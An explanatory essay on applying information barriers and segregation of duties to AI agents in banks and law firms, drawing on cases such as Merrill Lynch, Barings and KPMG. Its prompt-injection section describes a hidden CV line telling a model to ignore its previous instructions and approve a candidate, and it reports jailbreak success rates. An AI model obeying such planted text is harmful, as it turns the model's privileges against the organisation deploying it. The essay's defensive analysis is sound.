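# Information Barriers and Segregation of Duties for AI Agents

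## What is kept apart, and what an AI agent is allowed to do

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical limits that keeps information held by one part of an organisation from another part. Banks, law firms and intelligence agencies use these barriers, which are also called ethical walls, screens or, in older texts, Chinese walls. Segregation of duties, a related control, divides a sensitive task so that no single party can start, approve, carry out and record it. Organisations developed both controls for people and now have to decide how far the same rules fit AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, using credentials, a context window (the text available to the model at a given moment) and often a lasting memory.

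Some banks already treat agents as a kind of staff. Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had 134 "digital employees" working beside about 48,100 people in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). A digital employee can be a bundle of several agents. BNY gives it a login ID and an email address so that it can "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment", as chief executive Robin Vince said in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, an admiring profile from a company that sells AI software, reports nearly 140 digital employees, each with an employee number.

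Banks are warier of agents they do not run themselves. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked third-party agents because the banks struggle to tell customer-authorised activity from that of a rogue agent.

### Limits on knowing and limits on acting

An information barrier limits what a party may know, so that information given for one purpose isn't used for another. Without one, a trader might buy shares because a colleague is advising on a takeover, or a law firm might use one client's secrets to help that client's opponent. Need-to-know is a related but stricter rule. It requires both clearance and a task that calls for the information, which limits the damage any one careless or disloyal person can do. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection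 of Information in Computer Systems*, describes need-to-know as an example of least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires.

Segregation of duties limits what a party may do alone, whatever it knows. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual example, which is that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organisation can enforce segregation of duties in advance, by defining roles that nobody may hold together, or at the moment of action. Under the two-person rule, which applies at the moment of action, any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the second. A four-eyes rule, the form most familiar in banking, requires a second party to approve an action before it takes effect.

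Dividing duties guards against fraud and error. A dishonest employee has to find an accomplice, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* notes, and a second person may catch an honest mistake. NIST applies the same reasoning to the controls themselves, so that staff who administer access permissions do not also administer the audit function. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the arrangement to a safe-deposit box with two keys held by different people, where "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it.

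Information barriers and segregation of duties can conflict. A barrier limits what each party knows, but an approver who knows only the amount of a payment can do little to check it. An organisation that wants both controls has to decide what information the approver may see.

### A bank with four agents

Suppose a bank runs four agents. The advisory agent reads clients' confidential files and drafts valuations for the mergers team. The trading agent buys and sells shares. The payments agent prepares transfers, each of which needs approval before money leaves the bank. The coordinating agent assigns work to the other three and collects their results.

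Agents for these jobs already exist or are being developed. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* describes agents from the AI company Anthropic for pitchbooks (the presentations bankers use to court clients) and credit memos, and a Goldman Sachs project to automate the accounting for trades. One of BNY's first two types of digital employee validates payment instructions, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*.

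The bank prohibits one flow of information and one combination of powers. A client plans to take over a listed company, and the plan must not reach the trading agent. Until the plan is announced, the law restricts trading on it because it is material nonpublic information, meaning information that is not yet public and would matter to an investor's decision. The bank also prohibits any agent from both creating and approving the same payment. If the payments agent could do both, a single forged invoice would be enough to send money out of the bank.

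### What an agent's permissions consist of

A human employee's permissions mostly consist of a login and a list of systems. An AI agent's access has more parts, and limiting one of them can leave the others unrestricted.

An agent's identity is the account under which it acts, and its credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove that identity to other systems. Microsoft says in its security guidance on agents that teams consistently fail to answer cleanly whether an agent acts under its own identity, the borrowed authority of a user, or a mixture of the two. In the example bank, if the coordinating agent borrows the login of a director who is above the wall (allowed to see both sides of the barrier), the agent can see both sides too, and the logs may not show whether the director or the agent opened a file.

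Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as querying a database, sending mail, placing an order or releasing a payment. They determine what the agent can do, so segregation of duties takes effect mainly through them. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with an extra approval step for actions such as deletion or export.

An agent can also retrieve documents, often through a search index that returns the passages closest in meaning to a query. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, that ordinary files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open.

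Whatever the agent retrieves goes into its context window, along with its instructions and the replies from its tools. The model can draw on all of this at once, and nothing inside the window separates one item from another. Aggregation, which means combining individually harmless facts into a restricted conclusion, can therefore happen as soon as facts from separate systems are in the same window.

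Memory carries selected material into later sessions, where it can appear in a different task or to a different user. The last part of an agent's reach is the messages it sends to other agents. Lahjouji and Colaco say this channel is often overlooked because the end user never sees it.

Reviewing these parts one at a time can miss risks that arise when they are combined. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, similarly told Daly that control testing has examined individual steps, but with agents it must cover the whole sequence, including paths nobody expected.

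There is no settled way to set an agent's limits. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

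### Access to a document and the path of its content

Controlling where a document's content goes after someone opens it is much harder than controlling who may open it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the harder task putting strings on information. They gave the example of a tax adviser, who has to see a client's income but should not pass the figures to a firm that compiles mailing lists. A lock on the filing cabinet would not prevent this, because the adviser legitimately has the key. The theory of contextual integrity generalises the point by holding that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given.

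The takeover plan can leak in the same way. The bank denies the trading agent access to the client's folder but allows the advisory agent to read it. The advisory agent reports to the coordinating agent that the valuation is finished and that the client wants to announce the takeover by the end of the month. The coordinating agent, planning the coming weeks, tells the trading agent to expect heavy volume in the target's shares. Every agent opened only what its permissions allowed, but the substance of the plan still reached the trading agent.

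Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and restricting where anything derived from it may go. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early example, ADEPT, which tracked the classification of every input to a file and gave the output the highest classification among them. A similar scheme in the bank would put the plan's label on the coordinating agent's message, and software would block it. The drawback is that labels accumulate, so a coordinating agent that has read one restricted report may soon produce only restricted messages, even on unrelated subjects.

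Content also travels through records that people don't think of as documents, such as search logs. Lahjouji and Colaco note that a query reveals which records an agent was looking for. If the advisory agent searches for the target's loan agreements and the trading agent can read the log of that search, the trading agent can learn the target's name, which is the most valuable part of the plan.

So the bank cannot tell whether the trading agent can reach the plan just by reading that agent's list of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point about a user they called O'Hara. To know whether O'Hara could ever open a file, one has to check whether he can change the file's permissions, and then whether he can change who may change them. With AI agents, one also has to check whether the agent can ask another agent that already has access.

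### Prompt injection

All of this assumes that an agent works for the people who deployed it. Prompt injection undermines that assumption because the agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

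The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them, and thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully remove the weakness.

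*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken both. The participants were trying to break the models, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary document causes trouble. But even a 0.5% success rate is still a risk when a payments agent reads invoices from strangers, because a fraudster can keep sending them.

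Permission design therefore has to account for the possibility that an attacker could use an agent's powers at any moment. David C recommends limits outside the model and repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule, the payments agent could read a supplier's invoice but could not release money while doing so.

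### How an agent differs from an employee

Rules written for people rely on assumptions about people that rarely needed stating. Several of these assumptions are false for AI agents, and in some cases that is helpful.

An organisation can copy an agent, though each copy will have the same flaws as the original. Allwork.Space reported that BNY made many instances of its two types of agent and assigned each instance to a specific team, so that none has a broad view of the company. A bank might be able to afford a separate instance for every folder, though it could not afford a separate human adviser for each.

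An agent can also be reset by starting it again with an empty context window. This is an advantage over a banker who has read a takeover plan, because she cannot forget it at will and the bank has to keep her away from certain trades until the plan is public. The advantage holds only if nothing reached a log or the agent's memory before the reset. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in their survey that meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to memory.

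An agent's speed matters because many barriers have implicitly relied on reading being slow and tedious for people. An analyst with access to ten thousand files will open a few dozen. An agent reads far faster and does not get bored, so it can use the excess access that an analyst would leave unused.

A "Top Secret" stamp restrains a human reader partly because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, disclosure carries severe penalties. The threat of dismissal or prison does not deter an AI agent, and the penalty falls on the bank or the agent's supervisor instead. But an agent also lacks a person's financial motives for breaking the rules, since it has no debts and nobody can offer it a share of the proceeds.

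Finally, many agents may run on one model. The two-person rule requires only that the second user be different from the first, so two agents with separate logins formally satisfy it even if the same trick would fool both. Using a different model for the approver may help less than expected, because the competition's organisers identified attack strategies that transferred across 21 of 41 test behaviours and several model families.

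### Three views and four questions

People who design agent permissions start from three views. Some think an organisation should govern agents much as it governs employees, giving each an identity, a role and a responsible manager. Others think software outside the model should track data and block prohibited flows, whatever the model produces. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) defend the third view in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, arguing that fixed rules are too crude for agents, which need to judge from context what they may disclose and to whom.

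Four disputed questions test these views. Do barriers hold when there is something to gain by crossing them? Can a bank safely let any person or system, such as a compliance officer or the coordinating agent, see both sides of a barrier? Can access rules stop a party from inferring a secret from material it is allowed to read? Is a second approver an independent check if it runs on the same model as the first, or sees only what the first selects for it?

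## How banks, law firms and intelligence agencies keep functions apart

Organisations wrote most of the rules that keep colleagues' functions apart after someone misused confidential information or money and a court or regulator asked how the organisation had let it happen. When a bank gives an AI agent one of these jobs, the existing procedure applies to the agent too, so its details matter, including those that received little thought when it was written.

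### Merrill Lynch and the first barrier on Wall Street

In June 1966 the US brokerage house Merrill Lynch was preparing to sell a new issue of bonds for the Douglas Aircraft Company. Douglas told Merrill's underwriters, who were handling the sale, that production problems had substantially reduced the earnings it expected for that year and the next. This information was not public. *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (Poser, 1988) recounts that the underwriters told colleagues in institutional sales, who told some of the firm's large customers. Those customers sold their Douglas shares and also sold the stock short, betting that its price would fall. Meanwhile, Merrill was buying Douglas shares for other customers who had not been told. Time reported that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleged that 15 of Merrill's largest customers had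 received the tip.

Trading on such a tip was already unlawful. In the Cady, Roberts case of 1961, the SEC had held that a person with inside information must either disclose it or abstain from trading. An individual can follow that rule easily enough, but it is much harder for a firm that receives secrets in one department and trades all day in another, unless the firm can keep those secrets from its traders.

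Merrill settled without admitting the allegations, and the SEC issued its order on 25 November 1968. As part of the settlement, Merrill adopted a Statement of Policy, which Varn (1984) reprints in *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall*. The policy forbade underwriters to pass undisclosed information, or any conclusion based on it, to anyone outside their division. It made exceptions for senior executives, the legal department, people working directly on the offering, researchers whose views the underwriters wanted, and other firms that might join the underwriting. Anyone who received information through an exception was bound by the same terms.

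The clause about conclusions was farsighted, since a banker can give away a deal without handing over a document. But Merrill could enforce it only by telling people to obey. The SEC accepted the policy, though the commissioners said they could not determine in advance that it would prove adequate. They thought prompt publication of the news would be an effective preventive, because it would leave no secret to protect.

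### What the barrier does in law

Poser points out that a firm may want a barrier to stop information from reaching people who would misuse it, or to give itself a defence in court. A rule of agency law called imputation makes that defence harder. What an employee learns on the job counts as the employer's knowledge if it is relevant to the transaction and the employee had a duty to pass it on. The law can therefore treat a bank as knowing about a takeover even if its trader has never heard of it.

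The brokerage firm Shearson, Hammill tested the defence in the 1970s. Its investment bankers had received bad news about a client, Tidal Marine, while its salesmen were still recommending Tidal Marine shares to the public. When customers sued, Shearson argued that its wall had kept the news from the salesmen. The district court was not persuaded, reasoning that Shearson had chosen to take on duties to both the company and the customers and had to bear any commercial disadvantage of honouring both. The appeal court sent the case, *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill*, back for more fact-finding, partly to establish whether the wall had really existed, and the parties then settled.

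In 1980 the SEC created Rule 14e-3, which bans trading on secret information about a tender offer (a public bid for a company's shares). Under a narrow defence in the rule, a firm is not liable if the individual who decided to trade did not know the secret and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. Poser notes that the SEC nonetheless took the position that a firm holding such a secret could not trade for its own account.

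Congress made barriers compulsory in 1988. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires each registered broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, to establish, maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of material nonpublic information. The policies must be reasonably designed for the firm's business. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020), an outline for compliance staff, quotes the SEC's account of this duty and lists firms that paid penalties for weak controls. A firm can violate Section 15(g) by neglecting its barrier, even if nobody trades on the information.

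European law puts more weight on the defence. Under *Article 9 Legitimate behaviour*, part of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, a firm's trades are not insider dealing merely because it holds inside information. This protection applies only if the firm did not encourage the trade and had arrangements that effectively ensured that neither the person who decided on it nor anyone who may have influenced the decision held the information. Regulators can still pursue a firm that had an illegitimate reason for trading.

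The example bank would have trouble with the wording on influence, because the coordinating agent's tip about heavy volume looks much like influence on the trading agent. The article also fits agents poorly because it refers to the "natural person" (a human being) who made the decision. If the trading agent decided alone, it isn't obvious whose knowledge a court would examine.

### A takeover, from the first call to the announcement

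To follow the daily procedure through a single deal, suppose that people still do all the jobs at the example bank and a client calls about its plan to buy a listed company.

Banks divide their staff into two sides before confidential information arrives. Bankers and lenders who regularly receive it sit on the "private side", and traders, salespeople and research analysts sit on the "public side". The two sides have separate offices, files and computer systems. NASD, then the brokers' self-regulatory body, and the New York Stock Exchange listed these separations among the minimum elements of an adequate barrier in a joint memorandum (NASD, 1991).

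Firms get this basic step wrong surprisingly often. Barrack and colleagues describe a 2018 case against Mizuho Securities, where one trading desk handled companies' share buybacks. Staff put the details on an order system that a second desk on the same floor could open, and traders on the second desk passed them to other customers. The second desk had almost no need for the information, because an algorithm carried out nearly all the buybacks. After learning of the investigation, Mizuho cut off the second desk's access and moved the buyback work to the private side. It paid a $1.25 million penalty.

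After the call, the bankers report the plan to the control room, a small compliance team that tracks every secret in the firm. Barrack and colleagues call the business staff the first line of defence and the control room the second, with legal, compliance and risk staff behind them. So the system depends on a banker recognising that a conversation has become sensitive. In their outline, they give some triggers, such as a client asking for a specific proposal or a banker learning the name of a likely counterparty, but warn that no list can be complete.

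*Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012) summarises what examiners from the SEC and two self-regulators found at 19 broker-dealers. Deal teams sometimes told the control room about deals late. Some firms didn't list a deal until the client had formally hired them, even though the bankers might have known about it well before. The examiners liked systems that notified the control room automatically, and they wanted firms to record their reasons for judging information immaterial as well as material.

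The control room then puts the target company on the *watch list*. Few people can see this list, and compliance staff closely examine trading in the shares, which continues as usual. The bank doesn't halt trading because every trader would then know that something was going on. NASD required firms to record the date a security joined or left the list and the name of a banker or analyst who could answer questions about it.

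The bankers eventually need help from the public side, perhaps from an analyst who knows the target's industry. A banker who requests a valuation of one company by Friday has probably revealed the deal, and NASD warned that the scope or form of a request could by itself tip off the recipient. So the bank brings the analyst "over the wall" before making the request. Compliance records her name and department, the date, the company and the person who asked for her. From then on, the bank treats her as a temporary member of the investment banking department and monitors her trading accordingly.

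The control room later moves the company to the *restricted list*, often when the deal becomes public. The bank circulates this list widely and limits or forbids recommendations, trading for its own account and employees' personal trades involving companies on it. NASD asked for the time of each entry as well as the date, because a difference of an hour can determine whether a trade is suspicious.

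Compliance staff monitor trading throughout, and after the announcement they review who traded beforehand. NASD told firms to consider whether a trade was oddly timed or larger than usual for the employee, and cautioned that working in a "non-sensitive" department was not enough reason to exempt someone from review.

A case against Wells Fargo Advisors, in which the firm paid $5 million, shows how much can depend on that last step. One of its brokers learned from a customer that a private equity firm intended to buy Burger King, and he made $175,000 by trading on the news. An internal barrier could not have kept the news from him, because it came from outside the firm. Compliance staff reviewed his trades and saw that he had bought within ten days of the announcement, that he worked in Burger King's home city, and that he, many of his customers and the private equity firm were all Brazilian,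 but they closed the review. Barrack and colleagues add that the department had a backlog of up to ten months and kept no records of reviews that ended in "no findings".

### Whether a wall needs a restricted list behind it

When an information barrier works perfectly, a salesman can honestly recommend a company's shares based on public news while a banker at the same firm knows that the company is nearly bankrupt. The better the barrier, the more likely this is. This was the situation in *Slade*, and it started an argument in the *New York University Law Review* that people designing permissions for agents will probably have again.

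In a brief to the appeal court, the SEC proposed keeping the barrier and adding a restricted list. The firm would stop recommending a company's shares as soon as it took on a confidential assignment, before it learned any secrets. Two New York lawyers, Martin Lipton and Robert Mazur, had a similar scheme. Leonard Chazen objected that a barrier alone was enough, and Lipton and Mazur (1976) replied to him in *The Chinese Wall*.

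Chazen worried that if brokers went silent whenever another department had a secret, small investors would lose advice that might still be useful, since everyone else in the market is also working from incomplete information. He did not think a salesman who had been kept from knowing the secret was at fault for what he said. He would have stopped recommendations only when the secret was so important that nobody could make a sensible judgement without it.

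Lipton and Mazur answered that Chazen had no evidence that customers gained from such advice. They thought an ordinary customer would mind an occasional silence less than a recommendation that someone else in the firm knew to be wrong. The salesman might be blameless, but he spoke for a firm that had the information.

Their best point is that restricting a share can itself tip off investors. If a firm restricts a share only when it learns something momentous, investors will know that the news is big, though not whether it is good or bad. If the firm instead restricts shares at the start of every confidential assignment, whatever it has learned, outsiders can infer very little from any one restriction. A bank's software could leak information in the same way if it blocked the trading agent from a company's shares only on the day a takeover plan arrived.

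Lipton and Mazur conceded that a full restricted list has a drawback for commercial banks, which lend to so many companies that the list would leave their trust departments with little to buy. They thought investment banks could manage with one because they had fewer and shorter confidential relationships. That distinction was fair in 1976, but it became weaker once US law allowed commercial and investment banks to combine.

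Regulators eventually took something from both sides. By 1991 NASD expected firms with investment banking, research or arbitrage businesses to keep both a watch list and a restricted list. Shares on the watch list usually carry no restriction, so salesmen don't know about a deal for much of its life, much as Chazen wanted. Neither side could show how well the barriers worked, and later trading studies, such as *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* by Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, give some reason to doubt that they did.

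Varn also mentions that in a small firm the same person may do both jobs, which leaves nowhere to put a barrier. A flat ban on trading or recommending the affected shares may then be the only practical solution. This case matters more for AI than it did for brokers, because a single agent that both reads client files and places orders is in the same position, even at a large bank.

### Why one lawyer's conflict binds the whole firm

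Law firms start from a stricter position. Under Model Rule 1.10 of the American Bar Association (ABA), if a conflict of interest would stop one lawyer in a firm from taking a case, none of the lawyer's colleagues may knowingly take it either. The ABA's commentary explains the rule by treating a firm as essentially one lawyer for purposes of client loyalty. States adopt the ABA's model rules with changes.

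The rule applies even if a lawyer in Chicago has never met the colleague in Boston who knows the secret, because lawyers in a firm share profits, and often files and systems, and a client cannot check what they say to each other. A firm also owes its clients more than confidentiality. Someone who is being sued would reasonably object to finding their own law firm on the other side, even if its lawyers shared no documents.

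A bank may have one team advise a company while another trades its shares, but a law firm can't put two teams on opposite sides of a lawsuit and rely on a screen between them. The ABA's Model Rules accept a screen without the client's consent only in limited circumstances. The main one, which the ABA added in 2009, is when a lawyer brings a conflict from a previous firm.

Suppose a lawyer who defended the takeover target in a dispute joins the firm suing it. The new firm can keep the case if it promptly screens her from any part in it and gives her no share of the fee. It must also send the former client written notice describing the screen, promise to answer objections, and certify its compliance when the client asks. Not every state allows this. Where it is allowed, the former client, whose secrets are at risk, learns that the barrier exists and can challenge it, which is unusual among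 information barriers.

A screen does little good if it goes up after the new lawyer has spent a month talking with the litigation team. The ABA's commentary says a firm must act as soon as practical once it knows or should know that a screen is needed. A screen usually means that the lawyer doesn't discuss the case, her colleagues know not to discuss it with her, and she can't open the files.

The rules are more relaxed about support staff. A paralegal or secretary who worked for the other side doesn't disqualify the new firm, though the firm should ordinarily screen that person from the matter. This exception may not suit an AI agent, which could work on every matter in the firm at once, as a secretary usually doesn't. The ABA's ethics committee warned in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that an AI tool that learns from what lawyers type into it might reveal one client's information to lawyers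 working for another, even if only one firm uses the tool.

### *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG*

The leading English case on whether an information barrier is adequate involved the accounting firm KPMG. Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had chaired the Brunei Investment Agency, which KPMG audited. KPMG's forensic accountants had also learned a great deal about his finances while helping him in a large private lawsuit. Soon after that work ended, the Brunei government began to investigate money missing from the agency, and the agency asked KPMG to help trace it. The investigation was likely to lead to the prince.

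KPMG took the job and set up an information barrier. It chose staff who did not hold the prince's confidential information, gave them a separate secure office and computer server, and had people sign confidentiality undertakings. These precautions were careful by the standards of many firms, but the prince went to court to stop KPMG from doing the work. He won before the trial judge, lost in the Court of Appeal and won again in the House of Lords, whose decision was reported in 1999.

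Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, held that KPMG owed the same duty of confidence as a solicitor because it had been providing litigation support. A firm in that position has to show that there is no real risk of a former client's secrets reaching the people now acting against him. A real risk is one that is more than fanciful, though it need not be substantial. The law allowed firms to rely on information barriers to meet this test. A firm might satisfy a court with clear and convincing evidence that its barriers would work, but KPMG had not provided such evidence.

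The main problem was that KPMG had set up its barrier within a single department. The forensic accountants were used to working with each other, and many had worked on the prince's affairs. Lord Millett contrasted this with a barrier between departments such as audit and insolvency, which may occupy different offices and exchange few staff. He thought an effective barrier should be an established part of the firm's structure, because one set up for a single case depends too much on sworn assurances from the people it is supposed to restrain.

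How far this reasoning applies to agents depends on how the bank builds them. An organisation that starts a new agent for each client is also creating an ad hoc barrier, but two new agents have no habit of sharing information informally. If they write to the same memory or search the same index, though, information could pass between them as it could within KPMG's forensic department, even if the organisation chart shows them as separate. A judge who followed Lord Millett would presumably want evidence about those shared systems and give little weight to a statement that the agents had instructions not to share.

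### Clearances, compartments and originator control

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access to classified information. The person must have a need-to-know, an official must have found them eligible (what people usually mean by a clearance), and they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

The need-to-know condition is harder to apply than the clearance condition. Clearance follows a fixed procedure, but someone has to judge each time whether a task requires a document, and it is usually easier to say yes. Banks have the same problem. Barrack and colleagues call the standard "somewhat amorphous", and they list supervisors and staff in operations, human resources, finance, IT and tax among the people at a securities firm who might need to know a client's information.

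Compartments make decisions about who may see secrets less casual by giving each body of secrets a list of named people. Much of the modern practice dates from the Second World War and Ultra, the British name for intelligence from broken enemy ciphers. Germany could have learned from a single careless use of Ultra that its ciphers were insecure. Officers had to be formally admitted to the secret, and special units carried the messages to commanders in the field and made sure the commanders did not keep them.

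Ultra's guardians also restricted what commanders could do. A commander who learned from a decoded message where a convoy would be was supposed to have another plausible source, such as a reconnaissance flight, before attacking it. An action can reveal a secret as surely as a document can, a problem that Lipton and Mazur later described in stockbroking.

A person entering a compartment today receives a briefing, signs for it, and is debriefed on leaving. This resembles a banker's wall-crossing, but the agency keeps the material in approved rooms and on separate networks, and the duty of secrecy doesn't end after a few months, as a banker's can once a merger is announced.

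Originator control restricts what recipients may do with a document after it has been properly shared. The agency that produced a report marks it to show that recipients may not pass it on, or copy parts of it into another report, without that agency's permission. The restriction is meant to follow the content wherever it goes, which makes it a manual version of information-flow control. It depends on readers noticing and obeying the mark. It is also slow, because the originator must answer every request and may not understand why another agency needs the material. Too much separation is also dangerous, and the standard example is the pre-2001 wall between intelligence officers and criminal investigators at the FBI.

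Agencies add a two-person rule for the most dangerous tasks. US rules for storing and handling sensitive cryptographic keys require at least two authorised people to be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. A second person who doesn't understand the task adds very little protection.

System administrators were long a gap in these barriers, because they could reach files whose contents they had no need to know. In June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had taken a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency, its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. This was an admission that the people who maintain a barrier are often not constrained by it, whatever their rank. The later leak by Jack Teixeira, an air guardsman in IT support, suggests that the lesson didn't spread far.

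### Who may start, approve, pay and record

Accountants apply segregation of duties to each step of a payment. At the example bank, one employee would enter a supplier's invoice, a manager would approve it, a third person in treasury would release the money, and a bookkeeper would record the payment. Someone not involved in these steps would later compare the books with the bank statement.

Separating each pair of duties blocks a particular fraud. An employee who can both enter and approve invoices can invent a supplier and approve its bills. An employee who can both release and record payments can send money to a friend and record it as paid to a supplier. Smaller organisations often lack the staff to separate every duty, so they separate the pairs that would do the most damage in one person's hands and have an owner or senior manager review the rest.

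A corporate bribery scandal made much of this good practice a legal requirement in the United States. During the 1970s hundreds of companies told the SEC they had made questionable payments, often to foreign officials, and many had hidden the payments with false entries in their books. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and maintain a system of internal accounting controls. Those controls must give reasonable assurance that staff carry out transactions as management authorised, and that the company checks its recorded assets against its actual ones at reasonable intervals.

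NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, applies separation of duties to computer systems in control AC-5. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access permissions that support the separation. NIST's commentary adds that violations can span several systems, so checking each one alone is not enough. A related control requires two authorised people to approve chosen actions, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

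Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because it had not separated trading from settlement. Nick Leeson ran both its futures trading on the Singapore exchange and the settlement office there, which confirmed, paid for and recorded the trades. He put losing trades into an error account numbered 88888, and early on he had a systems consultant change the software so that most reports to London omitted the account.

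The bank's internal auditors visited Singapore in 1994 and reported that Leeson could start a transaction and then make sure it was settled and recorded as he wished. They recommended taking the settlement office away from him, but managers did not do so in time. The final losses of about £827 million bankrupted the bank, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1.

Head office in London also had a chance to stop the money. Leeson needed cash for the deposits that the exchange required against open positions, and London sent him hundreds of millions of pounds without properly checking his requests against the clients and trades that were supposed to explain them. The London staff were formally a second party, but what they knew about the payments came from Leeson. The manager who approves the payments agent's transfers will be in much the same position if the agent also writes the summary he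 reads.

### What the rules take for granted

All these arrangements assume that people in different jobs have different minds. Merrill's policy forbade disclosure from one person to another, and Article 9 is concerned with what the individual who made a decision knew. Poser opens his article with a joke from *The Mikado*, in which Pooh-Bah holds several offices of state, including that of Chancellor. When Ko-Ko wants private advice from him, he leads Pooh-Bah across the stage to a place "where the Chancellor can't hear us". A bank that gives one agent two job titles has a similar problem, and so, less obviously, does a bank whose agents have separate titles but write to a common memory.

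The rules also depend on confidential information moving slowly. To share it, a banker has to phone someone, walk to another floor or write an email, and most bankers do this only a few times during a deal, so a compliance officer can approve and log each wall-crossing. A coordinating agent might exchange thousands of messages with other agents in an afternoon, any of which could amount to a crossing. The bank must either have software make the approval decisions or give the agents far fewer reasons to communicate.

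Personal liability can deter some breaches that locks can't prevent. NASD wanted every employee to sign a statement that they understood the rules on inside information, KPMG's staff signed undertakings, and a screened lawyer certifies her own compliance and gives up her share of the fee. A manager who signed on an AI agent's behalf would be answerable for messages he had not read, and there would be too many for him to read.

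Finally, someone must be able to reconstruct what happened. Logs of an agent's activity could be far more complete than anything Wells Fargo kept about its broker. But the older records relied partly on people's memories. NASD let firms leave out their reasons for putting a company on the watch or restricted list, provided they recorded the name of someone who could explain those reasons to a regulator. An agent that has been reset since the decision would have no memory of its reasons, so the bank would have to make it record them at the time, and would still need some way to check that it had acted on those reasons.

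## The view that agents should be governed like employees

People who want organisations to govern AI agents like employees argue that an organisation that already has roles, conflict records, approval chains and auditors should extend them to agents, and repair them where they fail, before it builds anything new. They can hold this view and still accept that an agent has no fear of dismissal and may share a memory with other agents.

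### The case for extending existing rules

The strongest argument for this view is that much of what it requires already exists. A large law firm has a database of its clients, their opponents and its screened lawyers. A bank has a control room and a watch list. If the bank wrote separate rules for agents, it would have two records of who may know about a takeover, and someone would have to update both on the day the client called. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) warns law firms that keeping parallel versions of a wall in several systems creates gaps.

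Regulators and courts also know how to judge the existing arrangements. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the self-regulatory body that succeeded NASD, treats the rules for brokers as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as to any other tool. A broker still needs a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and the SEC would presumably not excuse it for leaking a takeover plan because the leak came from software rather than a banker. If a court asks for the kind of evidence that KPMG failed to provide, the firm can produce a list of who had access to what. Judges are used to reviewing such lists but have almost no experience assessing whether a language model is discreet.

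Existing rules also make a named person responsible for each job. Under Microsoft's guidance, every agent should have a named owner and a written statement of its purpose. If an agent has no owner, responsibility for it tends to fall to the security team, which neither chose the task nor benefits from it.

Finally, many failures with agents are familiar. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, describes people lending agents their passwords, giving them keys that never expire, and granting them far more access than a task needs. Security staff have fought these habits for decades and have standards for dealing with them.

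### Who holds this view, and what they sell

The view is popular among companies that sell identity and access software. Microsoft, which advises treating an agent as a "first-class principal", meaning an account holder in its own right, sells systems for managing such accounts. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends an AWS product at nearly every step. Pereyra writes for Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and has a partnership with Intapp, the main supplier of their conflict-checking software. His advice that firms connect their AI to their existing conflict systems also describes what Harvey offers.

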